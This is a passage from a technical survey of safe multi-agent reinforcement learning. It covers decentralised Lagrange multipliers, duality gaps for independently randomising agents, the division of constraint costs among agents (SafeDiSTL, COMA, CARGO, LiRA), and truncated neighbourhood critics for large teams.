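$$\frac{L\sqrt{N}\,\rho^{m}\alpha\sigma}{1-\rho^{m}} + N\varepsilon.$$

$L$ measures how strongly an agent's cost responds to the multiplier, $\alpha$ is the multiplier's step size, and $\sigma$ measures how much costs differ between agents. $\rho$ is between 0 and 1 and is smaller when disagreements fade faster, $m$ is the number of averaging rounds per step, and $\varepsilon$ is the error in each learned policy. More averaging reduces the first term, but policy errors add up across the team. In the experiments, each multiplier moved only 1% of the way towards its neighbours' average per step, so $\rho$ is close to 1 and the bound is loose.

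The bound also assumes that the average multiplier converges to the value a central controller would choose. This can fail when some agents have more neighbours than others, because each agent here takes a plain average over its neighbours, which gives well-connected agents more influence. Suppose three buildings in a row share a limit of 3 kW. The middle one has two neighbours and the others have one each, so the middle building has a weight of ½ and the others ¼ each. If the middle building uses 0.4 kW and the other two use 1.6 kW each, the total is 3.6 kW, which is over the limit. But the weighted average is 1 kW, an equal share of the limit, so the multiplier does not rise. Doubly stochastic weights, such as those Kahe and Kebriaei use, avoid this problem.

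In tests with seven buildings and ten random seeds, the method met the limit in every run, and energy cost only 0.086% more than under a central controller that knew the total consumption. The multipliers settled at 1.49 on average, compared with 2.11 under central control, which the uneven weights may partly explain. The result depended on letting the multiplier change. Of 414 agents trained with different fixed pairs of multipliers, one for the grid limit and one for unmet demand, only seven met the limit without postponing demand indefinitely.

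The method also ran with up to 1,000 agents. Buildings of the same type share a policy, so two policies were enough for every team size, and training both took 27 minutes in total. The multipliers still converged at 1,000 agents, and the running time grew in proportion to the number of agents. The comparison with a central controller covered only the seven-building case.

| Method | What neighbours exchange | What each agent observes | What the theory covers | Team size tested |
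|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Dec-PG, Lu and colleagues | Policy parameters and gradient estimates | Global state and all actions | Convergence to a stationary point | 5 in the main experiment |
| Kahe and Kebriaei | Multipliers and critic weights | Global state, all actions and its own costs | Agreement on multipliers and convergence to an equilibrium | 5 |
| Amaya-Corredor and colleagues | Multipliers | Its own state and costs | Limited disagreement and, under further conditions, limited violation | 7 against a central controller, up to 1,000 for scaling |

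None of the three methods was tested on agents that, like the robots in many teams, have only local observations and can affect each other's states.

### A gap that better critics cannot close

Even if the agents agree exactly on the multiplier, they may not reach the best policy. Suppose two agents play a single-step game in which each chooses A or B, and the budget allows an expected cost of 0.25.

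| Choices | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 1 | 1 |
| Both choose B | 0 | 0 |
| One chooses A, the other B | −1 | 0 |

Suppose the agents choose A independently, with probabilities $p$ and $q$. Their expected reward is

$$pq - p(1-q) - q(1-p) = 3pq - p - q,$$

and their expected cost is $pq$, which must be at most 0.25. Since $p + q$ is never less than $2\sqrt{pq}$, the reward is at most $\sqrt{pq}\,(3\sqrt{pq} - 2)$. Within the budget, $\sqrt{pq}$ is at most 0.5, so the bracket is negative and the reward cannot exceed 0. The best the agents can do is always choose B.

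The agents would do better with a shared coin. If both choose A on a quarter of the flips and B on the rest, their choices always match. Their expected reward is 0.25, and they use the full budget.

The multiplier method effectively aims for this higher value. At a price of $\lambda$ on the excess cost, both choosing A is worth $1 - 0.75\lambda$, and both choosing B is worth $0.25\lambda$. A mismatch is always worse than both choosing B, and independent random choices cannot beat the best of these fixed options. The dual value is the lowest maximum over all prices:

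$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max\{\,1 - 0.75\lambda,\; 0.25\lambda\,\} = 0.25,$$

which occurs at $\lambda = 1$. The duality gap is the difference between this value and the best that the agents can achieve within the budget, so here it is 0.25. Strong duality means that the gap is zero.

During training, the multiplier moves back and forth around 1, much as it did at the junction. When it is below 1, both agents choose A and the cost is four times the limit. When it is above 1, both choose B and get no reward.

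The gap would remain even if a centralised critic predicted every reward and cost in the table exactly, because the actors choose independently. To close it, the agents need to base their choices on something they share, such as the same stored list of random numbers. If they play repeatedly, a shared clock is enough, since both can choose A in every fourth round.

A multiplier that keeps changing during operation could provide the same kind of signal, since both agents would switch between A and B as it crossed 1. The agents' copies of the multiplier would have to agree closely near 1 to avoid a mismatch. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues did not test such a case, and their separate training assumes that rewards add up across agents, which is not true here.

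Independent learning has a related weakness. *Independent Learning In Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) proposes a method for finding approximate constrained Nash equilibria, where no agent can gain by changing its policy alone while respecting the limit. Each agent observes its own actions and rewards and a shared state. The games studied include teams with a common reward. In the example above, always choosing B is such an equilibrium, but so is choosing A half the time. In the second equilibrium, the reward is −0.25 and the cost is exactly at the limit of 0.25. If one agent chose A more often, the reward would rise but the team would exceed the limit, and if it chose A less often, the reward would fall.

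### The general result

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that constrained cooperative problems can have a duality gap even when every agent observes the global state. (The conference lists the paper as *On the Hardness of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.) They describe a policy by its occupation measure $\nu(s, \mathbf{a})$, the discounted share of time the team spends in state $s$ taking joint action $\mathbf{a}$. Expected reward and cost are linear in this measure.

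For a single agent, the possible occupation measures form a convex set, which means that a mixture of any two is also possible. The constrained problem is then a linear programme with no duality gap. For two agents with a factorised policy, the measure must also satisfy

$$\nu(s, a_1, a_2)\,\nu(s) = \nu(s, a_1)\,\nu(s, a_2).$$

Mixtures can break this condition. With the shared coin, each agent chooses A a quarter of the time, always together with the other. If they chose independently, both would choose A only $0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.0625$ of the time.

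Without a budget, this restriction doesn't lower the best reward that agents can achieve if they all observe the state, because some fixed choice of actions in each state is optimal and a fixed choice is always factorised. With a budget, the best joint policy may have to randomise, and agents that randomise independently may not be able to match it. Chen and colleagues give an example with a duality gap of ¾. They also show that the dual value equals the reward of the best joint policy, so there is a gap exactly when no factorised policy can match that reward within the constraints.

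For a method that alternates between updating the policy and the multiplier, their bound on the violation includes a term equal to twice the duality gap, which does not shrink with more training. They also propose a method without a multiplier, but its bound has a different error term, which disappears only when the action values factorise in a particular way. Neither method is always better. In one problem they construct, the multiplier method always produces policies that break the limit, while the alternative converges to the optimum. In another, the alternative fails and the multiplier method succeeds.

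The one-step game shows how a method without a multiplier can get stuck. Suppose the method raises the reward while the team is within budget and reduces the cost otherwise. If both agents start by choosing A half the time, choosing A more often would raise the reward but exceed the budget. The reward stays near −0.25, although the agents could earn 0 by always choosing B.

### Which policies have strong duality

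Two papers appear to contradict this result. Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, state that strong duality holds for teams with partial observations, even when the agents randomise independently. Their longer follow-up, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023), makes the same claim and builds a training framework on it.

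The one-step game is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. The theorem's setting has infinitely many steps, but the game fits it if every later step has no reward or cost. The best factorised policy then earns 0, while the dual value is 0.25.

The error is in how the proof treats mixed policies. Each agent draws a policy at random, independently of the others, and the proof then applies a minimax theorem that requires a convex set. But the set of independent draws is not convex in the required sense. For example, to mix equally between "both choose A" and "both choose B", the agents must share a coin flip, because with separate flips their choices would differ half the time.

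The proof works if the team can use shared randomness to choose one policy for every agent before each episode. Each agent then acts on its own history as before, with no further communication needed during the episode. Because the team can now mix over sets of policies and the objective is linear in the mixture, the minimax theorem applies. The dual value does not change, because for any fixed multiplier the best mixture is no better than the best set of policies in it.

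| Policies allowed | Strong duality | Best reward in the one-step game |
|---|---|---|
| One joint policy for the whole team | Holds | 0.25 |
| Factorised policies, selected with a common coin | Holds | 0.25 |
| Factorised policies, with independent randomisation | Can fail | 0 |

A team with one joint policy is mathematically a single agent, so the single-agent result that Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) applies to it. The result does not automatically extend to factorised policies. The graph-based method CG-CMARL relies on a strong-duality claim for such policies, and that claim needs checking against this game. Limiting a critic's input to nearby agents does not remove the duality gap either.

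Amaya-Corredor and colleagues cite the same single-agent result for their own factorised policies. The conclusion holds in their case, but it depends on extra assumptions about the problem. If agents do not affect each other's states, and every reward and cost is a sum of separate terms for each agent, the team's totals depend only on how often each agent takes each action in its own states, not on whether the agents' choices are correlated. Independent policies can then match the totals of any joint policy, so the gap is zero. A cost for collisions depends on several agents at once and cannot be split this way, so the guarantee no longer applies.

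## How is a team's violation charged to the agents that caused it?

A centralised cost critic can predict how far the team will exceed its limit, because this requires only the team's total cost. But improving each actor requires working out whether that agent's own action affected the total, which researchers call the credit assignment problem.

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the problem using three robots that push a shared load towards a goal. To get the load past an obstacle, one robot has to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forwards. If the load hits the obstacle and all three receive the same penalty, training discourages all three pushes, including the two that were right. The robots can end up deadlocked in front of the obstacle.

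Giving every robot the same penalty is still correct on average. If a robot's push has no effect on the cost, high costs are equally likely whatever it does, so the updates cancel over many samples. But each robot's signal is noisy. If ten robots contribute equally and independently to a cost, 90% of the variance in each one's signal comes from the other nine. Stopping is also an easy way to reduce the cost before the robots have learned who should push where, because a load that stands still never hits anything.

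### Dividing the cost in SafeDiSTL

SafeDiSTL starts from a rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time, such as "the load never touches an obstacle". Each rule has a numerical margin, which here is the smallest clearance during the episode. If the margin is negative, the load overlapped the safety zone around an obstacle, and the episode's cost is the depth of the worst overlap.

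To place this cost in time, the method adds a charge only when the violation becomes deeper than ever before. If $v_t$ is the violation after step $t$ and $m_t = \max(m_{t-1}, v_t)$ is the worst so far, the new cost is

$$\Delta c_t = m_t - m_{t-1}.$$

Suppose the overlap over five steps is 0, 2, 5, 4 and 6 cm. The new costs are 0, 2, 3, 0 and 1, which add up to the worst overlap, 6 cm. The total always equals the worst overlap because SafeDiSTL does not discount the costs. A budget on this cost limits how deep a violation gets but not how long it lasts. Once the overlap has reached 5 cm, it can stay at 4 cm for the rest of the episode at no further cost.

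The next step divides each new cost among the agents. The method differentiates the episode's margin through the simulator's equations of motion, while holding the other sampled actions fixed. This gives the sensitivity $z_{i,t}$, the size of the effect that a small change in agent $i$'s action at step $t$ would have on the violation. The exact margin depends on a single worst moment, so the derivative uses a smooth approximation, but the cost itself stays exact. The agent's share and charge are

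$$w_{i,t} = \frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}}, \qquad \tilde{c}_{i,t} = N\,\Delta c_t\,w_{i,t}.$$

The factor $N$, the number of agents, makes the average charge equal to the team's cost. Suppose the overlap deepens from 2 to 5 cm, the reward advantage is 1 and the Lagrange multiplier is 0.5. Ignoring the critics' predictions, the three robots receive these signals:

| Robot | Sensitivity | Share | Charge | Signal with divided cost | Signal with equal cost |
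|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 0.8 | 7.2 | −2.6 | −0.5 |
| Second | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.55 | −0.5 |
| Third | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.55 | −0.5 |

The average charge is 3, the same as the team's new cost. Training discourages all three actions with equal shares, but with divided shares it strongly discourages the first robot's action and encourages the other two.

### Local critics with a centralised reference

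SafeDiSTL uses two kinds of cost critic. A local critic, $V_C^i(o_i, m)$, predicts an agent's future charges from that agent's own observation. A centralised critic, $V_C^g(s, m)$, predicts the team's average future charge from the global state. Both also take the worst violation so far, $m$, because an overlap of 4 cm adds a charge of 4 if it is the first, but no charge if the load has already overlapped by 5 cm. The state does not record $m$, so a cost critic given only the state would have to average over the two cases.

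Each actor learns from the shared reward advantage minus $\lambda$ times its local cost advantage. The centralised cost critic affects the actors only indirectly, through a consistency penalty in the critics' training:

$$\zeta\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i V_C^i - V_C^g\Big)^2,$$

where $\zeta$ sets the penalty's strength. If the local critics predict 4, 1 and 1, their average is 2. If the centralised critic predicts 3, the penalty draws the two figures together.

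The penalty cannot make up for missing inputs, because each local critic still receives only its own agent's observation. At best, the centralised critic gives the local critics a steadier target than the sampled charges do.

SafeDiSTL adjusts the multiplier using the team's average cost before it is split among the robots. The update is the usual one, except that SafeDiSTL divides the excess by the budget and caps the multiplier. Limits on individual robots have their own critics, budgets and multipliers, so a small share of the load's cost does not reduce a robot's penalty for its own collisions.

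### Where the charges can mislead

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the total does not guarantee that each actor's update points in the right direction. An agent can lower its charge by reducing the violation or by shifting some of its share to another agent. Suppose one of two robots can choose between two actions. The first leads to a team cost of 2, with the robot's share at 0.5, and the second leads to a team cost of 3, with its share at 0.2. The robot's charge is $2 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 2$ for the first action and $2 \times 3 \times 0.2 = 1.2$ for the second. Training on the charge favours the second action, even though that action makes the team's violation worse.

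Timing can also cause the wrong agent to be charged. Suppose robot A shoves the load and lets go, and the load drifts into the obstacle while robot B is touching it. When the overlap begins, only B's action can still affect it, so B receives nearly the whole charge. The method finds a high sensitivity for A's earlier shove but multiplies it by the new cost at that moment, which is zero. A's critic learns only from A's own charges, so A has little reason to push more gently.

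The sensitivity measures the size of an agent's influence, not its direction. If one robot pushes the load towards the obstacle and another pushes it away, both may receive the same charge. The second robot can still learn that its push helps, because pushing harder reduces the violation and therefore the charge, but it must compare many episodes to learn this.

SafeDiSTL also needs a differentiable simulator, which is hard to build for tasks with a lot of physical contact. Zheng and colleagues suggest estimating the derivatives by varying each action slightly and rerunning the simulator. Three robots with two-dimensional actions over 500 steps have 3,000 numbers to vary, so doing this directly would take thousands of extra runs per episode.

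### What the experiments found

Zheng and colleagues tested SafeDiSTL on three tasks, using six training seeds per method. Within each task, every method had the same number of simulation steps. In the transport task, three robots push a load past one to three obstacles. In navigation, four agents pass through two staggered barriers while staying close enough to communicate. In traffic control, six outer regions control how many vehicles enter a shared core, which must not become overloaded. Safe success means reaching the goal without any violation during the episode.

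| Task and measure | SafeDiSTL | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO | MAPPO, no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, one obstacle: safe success | 35.6% | 7.0% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Transport, two obstacles: safe success | 16.2% | 4.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Transport, three obstacles: safe success | 3.5% | 2.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Navigation: safe success | 43.9% | 32.8% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| Traffic: completed trips relative to MAPPO | 71% | 43% | 48% | 100% |

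SafeDiSTL's lead is clearest with one obstacle, where its results had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points between seeds. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL avoided violations in 17.4% of episodes and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 21.2%, a difference within the spread between seeds.

In navigation, SafeDiSTL and MAPPO-Lagrangian stayed connected about equally often (54.7% and 56.6%). SafeDiSTL led because it reached the goal more often, in 71.9% of episodes compared with 53.0% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. In traffic, all three constrained methods were similarly safe, cutting the time above the core's limit to less than 1% of MAPPO's, and SafeDiSTL completed more trips.

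### Does the division explain the lead?

Besides dividing cost differently from the two constrained baselines, SafeDiSTL has all its agents share one actor network, which learns from every agent's experience, while the baselines train a separate actor for each agent. SafeDiSTL also tracks the maximum violation, while the baselines count the violation at every step.

A fairer test keeps the shared actor and gives every agent an equal share. Zheng and colleagues trained four such variants, combining two forms of cost (the running maximum or the violation at each step) with two ways of updating the multiplier (fixed steps or the Adam optimiser, which adapts its step size).

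In transport, all four did far worse than SafeDiSTL. With one obstacle, the best reached 5.6% safe success, compared with 35.6% for SafeDiSTL. The two variants that used the running maximum kept the load clear of the obstacle in about 75% of episodes but reached the goal in only 0.5% and 8.4%, as one would expect from deadlock.

The navigation results are harder to interpret. The best equal-share variant had 12.0% safe success, compared with 43.9% for SafeDiSTL. But MAPPO-Lagrangian, which also gives every agent the same cost signal, reached 32.8%, so equal shares can't be the only reason the variants failed. The two variants that used the running maximum reached the goal about half the time but stayed connected in less than 3% of episodes, which suggests that the penalty was too weak.

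In traffic, an equal-share variant with the running maximum and fixed multiplier steps did at least as well as SafeDiSTL. It kept 79% of MAPPO's trips, compared with 71% for SafeDiSTL. Vehicles spent 7.9% as much time in the core as under MAPPO, compared with 8.8% for SafeDiSTL, though the time above the limit was 0.5%, compared with 0.3%. This is probably because every region affects the core in the same way, by admitting vehicles, so equal shares are already close to right.

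Changing how the multiplier was updated had a larger effect there than changing the shares. When the same equal-share variant updated its multiplier with Adam, it completed as many trips as MAPPO and overloaded the core just as much.

None of the variants removed the centralised cost critic or its consistency penalty, so the experiments do not isolate what that critic contributes. The transport task would be a poor test of it, because each robot observes the load, the obstacles and the positions and velocities of both other robots, which is nearly the whole global state. In the traffic task, agents do not observe the queues in other outer regions, so a centralised critic has more information to add.

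### Asking what would have happened otherwise

A centralised critic that takes the joint action can assign cost without derivatives of the simulator. The counterfactual baseline in COMA, which Foerster and colleagues designed for reward, carries over directly to a cost critic $Q_C$:

$$A_C^i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q_C(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i \mid h_i)\,Q_C\big(s, (a'_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})\big),$$

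where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. Suppose two robots collide at the junction after each went with probability one half, while a third was parked nearby. The shared cost advantage is 0.75 for all three. If either crossing robot had chosen again, the expected cost would have been 0.5, so each has a counterfactual advantage of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The parked robot's choice makes no difference, so its advantage is 0.

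*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* explains that subtracting this baseline does not bias the gradient, because the baseline does not depend on the agent's own action. SafeDiSTL's shares lack this guarantee, since they do depend on that action.

The method relies on the critic's predictions for actions that the agent did not take. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) points out that those predictions are accurate only if the agent has tried the actions often enough in the same state. A team that has become safe rarely tries dangerous actions, so the critic's predictions for them may be inaccurate. COMA weights each alternative by its probability, so errors about rare actions have little effect on its baseline, but a baseline that uses one fixed default action depends entirely on the prediction for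 that action.

*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) applies a counterfactual comparison to the risk of collisions between merging vehicles. For each action a vehicle could take, a learned model generates eight possible futures, and the average cost of the worst two measures the action's risk. The vehicle's responsibility is the amount, if any, by which its action's risk exceeds the expected risk of a somewhat safer policy. If its action has a risk of 10 and the safer policy averages 4, its responsibility is 6. When an update to the policies would use up the safety margin, vehicles with more responsibility have to reduce their risk by more.

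Teng and colleagues also tested equal responsibility using three seeds. The success rate fell from 88.0% to 59.3% in light traffic and from 31.0% to 13.0% in dense traffic, but only from 50.7% to 49.7% in medium traffic. Average speed in dense traffic fell from 22.0 to 13.9 metres per second, and crashes rose slightly. As in the transport task, equal responsibility seems to have made agents hold back without making the team safer.

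Counterfactual charges need not add up to the team's cost. Shapley values, which *Who is Responsible?* (2024) uses to explain safety violations, do add up to it. An agent's Shapley value is its average effect over every order in which the agents could join the group. MACPO's sequential accounting would give one robot at the junction a cost advantage of 0.25 and the other 0.5, with their order determining which gets which. The Shapley value gives each robot 0.375, for the same total of 0.75. The number of groups to evaluate doubles with each extra agent and reaches 1,024 for ten agents.

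### Counting agents instead of tracking them

A difference reward compares the team's total with what it would be without one agent. This is much simpler to calculate if the cost depends only on how many agents use each resource. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that in these problems, removing an agent affects only the resource it used, so all the other terms cancel.

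Suppose a shipping lane has room for 10 ships, and each ship above that adds a cost of 1. With 12 ships the cost is 2, and removing any one ship would reduce it to 1. Each ship in the lane is therefore charged 1, and ships elsewhere are charged nothing. The calculation needs only the number of ships in the lane, not the global state. The charges work as learning signals, but they don't divide the total cost among the ships, because they add up to 12, six times the actual cost.

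*Constrained multiagent reinforcement learning for large agent population* (Ling, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studies constrained teams whose interactions depend on the number and types of agents, regardless of their identities. It finds that standard Lagrangian methods perform poorly here because they do not identify which agents contribute most to the violations. The paper's alternative method builds on fictitious play, in which each agent responds to the others' past behaviour. *Reinforcement learning for sequential decision making with constraints* (Ling, 2023) describes this method as assigning credit for both the objective and the constraints. In tests on maritime traffic and vehicle routing, the method kept violations low and needed significantly less experience than the previous best methods. Counting agents by type is not enough for tasks like transport, where the violation depends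 on where each robot stands and how it pushes.

### Charging the agent that can yield most cheaply

The agent that caused a violation is not always the one that should change its behaviour. *Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes two robots that approach a narrow corridor, one of which carries an urgent package. Either robot could give way. The team loses less if the one without the package does, but both may wait if they receive equal penalties.

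Their method, LiRA, keeps one multiplier $\lambda$ for the team, learns a share $\rho_i$ for each of the $N$ agents, and penalises agent $i$ by $N\lambda\rho_i$ per unit of cost. With $\lambda = 1$ and shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the two robots receive penalties of 1.6 and 0.4 for the same collision, so the first has more reason to wait. Cao and colleagues prove that in convex games, under further conditions, different shares lead to different equilibria. Changing the shares can change the agents' total reward, but every constraint that was exactly at its budget stays there. In tests on four tasks with 3 to 400 agents, LiRA raised the average total reward by up to 29% over equal shares and agent-specific multipliers.

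LiRA adjusts the shares by trial, running at least two continuations of several updates each from a saved point in training and comparing the rewards that follow. It then discards the continuations, so each adjustment requires extra experience. LiRA is designed for agents with their own rewards, whereas in a team with one shared reward, each agent's update already includes what the others lose by giving way.

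## How much of the global state can a cost critic drop as the team grows?

A cost critic that takes the global state as input has more to learn with every agent added to the team. In many large systems, however, distant agents hardly affect each other, so a critic can take only a κ-hop neighbourhood as input with little loss of accuracy. How small κ can be depends on how quickly an agent's influence fades with distance. Some safety limits apply jointly to distant agents, and a small κ is unsuitable for these.

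### What grows with the team

Suppose ten agents are arranged in a line, each with 5 states and 3 actions. Each agent has 15 state-action pairs, so the team has $15^{10}$, or about $5.8 \times 10^{11}$, joint combinations, and a tabular critic needs an entry for each. A table for one agent and its two immediate neighbours needs only $15^3 = 3{,}375$ entries, and a table for all agents within two hops needs $15^5 = 759{,}375$. With 20 agents, the joint table grows to about $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ entries, while each local table stays the same size.

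The saving depends on the shape of the network. On a square grid where each agent has four neighbours, a two-hop neighbourhood contains 13 agents. A table for it needs about $1.9 \times 10^{15}$ entries, more than the joint table for all ten agents in the line.

Most critics are neural networks, and their input grows much more slowly. With one input for each possible state and action of each agent, ten agents need 80 inputs and a hundred need 800. A first layer of 512 units then grows from about 41,000 weights to 410,000. The total number of weights grows faster if every agent has its own cost critic on the global state, as in MACPO, because doubling the team doubles both the number of critics and the input to each.

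A function with a small input can still be hard to learn, because the number of situations for which the network must predict costs grows exponentially with the size of the team, and the training data cover almost none of them. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, point out that function approximation greatly reduces computation but the resulting loss of performance may not be small. The other agents' behaviour can also add noise to each actor's updates, as in the earlier coin-toss example.

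Centralised training also has to gather every agent's data in one place. With a hundred robots in a line, a central trainer needs a hundred records per time step, whereas a two-hop critic needs at most five. Updating agents one after another takes longer in a larger team too. If each update takes two seconds, a round takes 20 seconds for ten agents and 200 seconds for a hundred. A smaller critic shortens each update, but the agents still have to update in turn.

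### Why distant agents matter less

Qu and colleagues study networks in which an agent's next state depends on its action, its current state and the current states of its immediate neighbours. Each agent chooses its action based only on its own state, and its reward depends only on its own state and action. Their argument also applies to a cost between 0 and 1.

Compare two situations that are identical within κ hops of agent $i$ but differ further away. The difference can move only one hop closer per time step, so it takes at least $\kappa + 1$ steps to reach agent $i$. Until then, the agent's expected costs are the same in both situations. After that, they can differ by at most 1 per step, so

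$$\big|Q_C^i(s, \mathbf{a}) - Q_C^i(s', \mathbf{a}')\big| \;\le\; \sum_{t=\kappa+1}^{\infty} \gamma^t \;=\; \frac{\gamma^{\kappa+1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Each extra hop multiplies the bound by γ. More generally, under spatial correlation decay, the difference is at most $c\rho^{\kappa+1}$ for some constant $c$ and rate $\rho$ below 1.

Discounting guarantees only a slow decay. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 2$, the bound is 7.29, while the total discounted cost is at most 10. Reducing the bound to 1% of that maximum requires $\kappa = 43$, or $\kappa = 458$ if $\gamma = 0.99$, and few teams are that large.

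Influence fades faster if agents' states and actions soon stop depending on their starting conditions. Qu and colleagues prove that if the distribution of each agent's state and action approaches its long-run form at a rate $\mu$, the decay rate improves from $\gamma$ to $\gamma\mu$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\mu = 0.5$ and the constant in the convergence condition set to 1, the bound for $\kappa = 2$ falls from about 97 to about 0.5. A truncated critic is therefore most accurate in systems where disturbances die out quickly, such as a queue that empties every few minutes.

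Some safety budgets do not discount cost. For these, a distant agent's influence is still delayed, as argued above, but discounting no longer shrinks it. In a 50-step episode, an agent three hops away could still affect the cost of 47 steps.

### What truncation leaves out

A truncated critic averages over the agents outside its neighbourhood. Qu and colleagues show that any weighted average keeps the critic's error within the bound $c\rho^{\kappa+1}$. Each actor then learns from the values of nearby agents only:

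$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in N_i^\kappa} \hat{Q}_j\big(s_{N_j^\kappa}, a_{N_j^\kappa}\big),$$

where $N_i^\kappa$ is agent $i$'s κ-hop neighbourhood and $\hat{Q}_j$ is agent $j$'s truncated critic. With $\kappa = 0$, this is independent learning.

If each agent chooses its actions based only on its own state, omitting distant agents' states from an accurate critic's input need not bias the actors' updates. Exact centralised and decentralised critics give the same average update for the same reason.

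Leaving distant agents' costs out of the actor's signal causes bias, because the agent no longer learns about harm it causes more than κ hops away. Correlation decay keeps that harm small. Temporal-difference learning can add further error, because it treats the neighbourhood as the whole system.

Qu and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches a stationary point of the team's reward, with an error of order $\rho^{\kappa+1}$. The amount of computation depends on the size of the largest neighbourhood rather than the size of the team. Their result does not cover safety constraints.

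### Adding a safety limit for each agent

*Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends truncation to constrained teams. Each agent has its own safety limit and Lagrange multiplier, and its cost depends on its own states and actions. An agent's behaviour can still affect whether its neighbours meet their limits, because it affects which states they reach.

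The method also allows limits that are not expected totals. A limit can be any smooth function of how often an agent visits each state and takes each action. For example, a limit can require an agent to spread its time over many states. The algorithm converts the function into an ordinary reward by calculating how much one more visit would change its value.

Each round has three steps:

1. The agents run their current policies and exchange states and actions within κ hops. Each agent uses these data to train a truncated reward critic and a truncated cost critic.
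2. Each agent sets its multiplier according to how far it exceeds its own limit.
3. Neighbours share their multipliers and their critics' predictions. Each agent then updates its actor using the average of $\hat{Q}_R^j - \mu_j \hat{Q}_C^j$ over its neighbourhood, where $\mu_j$ is agent $j$'s multiplier.

An agent therefore learns to avoid actions that push a neighbour over its limit, without needing the global state. Each actor also takes its neighbours' states as input, so the agents must keep communicating after training, unlike those of Qu and colleagues.

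The multiplier update differs from the usual one. In the standard update, the multiplier accumulates past violations. Ying and colleagues instead recalculate it in each round:

$$\mu_i = \Big[\frac{\eta\,(J_C^i - d_i)}{n}\Big]_0^{\bar\mu},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size, $n$ is the number of agents, and the brackets keep the result between 0 and a maximum $\bar\mu$. An agent exactly at its limit has a multiplier of zero, so some violation must remain to keep the multiplier positive. If ten agents each need a multiplier of 1, the remaining violation is 1 with $\eta = 10$ and 0.1 with $\eta = 100$. Larger steps also reduced violations in the experiments, sometimes with slightly lower reward.

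### How fast it converges, and how close it gets

With exact values, the error after $T$ updates is of order $T^{-2/3}$ plus a truncation error of order $\phi_0^{2\kappa}$. Running eight times as many updates cuts the first term to a quarter, but more training does not reduce the second. The error is the squared distance from satisfying the conditions for a stationary point, so it does not measure how far the policy is from the best one.

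When the agents learn from samples, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-1.5}$ updates with about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ episodes each, or about $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ samples in total. Halving the error takes about 11 times as many samples.

The number $\phi_0$ is the factor by which influence shrinks with each hop. The table shows the truncation term for two values of $\phi_0$, along with the size of a local table in the line of agents with 5 states and 3 actions.

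| κ | Agents in the neighbourhood | Table entries | $\phi_0^{2\kappa}$ for $\phi_0 = 0.5$ | $\phi_0^{2\kappa}$ for $\phi_0 = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3,375 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 5 | 759,375 | 0.0625 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 7 | 170,859,375 | 0.0156 | 0.53 |

Each extra hop makes the table 225 times larger. The extra hop reduces the truncation term by three quarters when $\phi_0 = 0.5$, but by only about a fifth when $\phi_0 = 0.9$.

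These figures leave out a constant that can be large. Let $M_{ij}$ be the most that agent $j$'s state and action can change the probabilities of agent $i$'s next state, on a scale from 0 to 2. The theory requires

$$\sum_j \phi_0^{-d(i,j)} M_{ij} \;\le\; \chi \;<\; \frac{2}{\gamma} \quad \text{for every agent } i,$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the number of hops between the agents. The error in a truncated value is then at most $c_0\phi_0^\kappa$. For costs between 0 and 1, $c_0 = 2\gamma\chi/(2 - \gamma\chi)$. The same bound appears without safety constraints in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023).

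A modest increase in interaction can make the bound useless, even if $\phi_0$ is unchanged. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, $\phi_0 = 0.5$ and each agent's influence on itself is 1. If each immediate neighbour's influence is 0.2, then $\chi = 1.8$ and $c_0$ is about 8.5, so the bound at $\kappa = 3$ is about 1.1. If each immediate neighbour's influence is 0.3, then $\chi = 2.2$ and $c_0$ is 198, so the bound at $\kappa = 3$ is about 25, which is more than the largest possible total cost of 10.

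### When policies spread influence

Ying and colleagues' proof has a gap because the condition on $M_{ij}$ covers the environment but not the agents' policies. Suppose vehicles drive in a convoy, and each vehicle's next speed depends only on its own action. The vehicles then don't influence each other through the environment, so the condition holds for any $\phi_0$ above zero, and the claimed truncation error can be arbitrarily small.

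But suppose each driver usually copies the current speed of the vehicle ahead. If the third vehicle from the back brakes, the one behind it brakes one step later, and the last vehicle brakes a step after that. With $\kappa = 1$, the third vehicle's update leaves out this effect on the last vehicle, two hops away. A larger $\kappa$ does not necessarily help, because the method also lets policies react to agents $\kappa$ hops away. If each vehicle copies the one $\kappa$ places ahead, braking spreads $2\kappa$ places in two steps.

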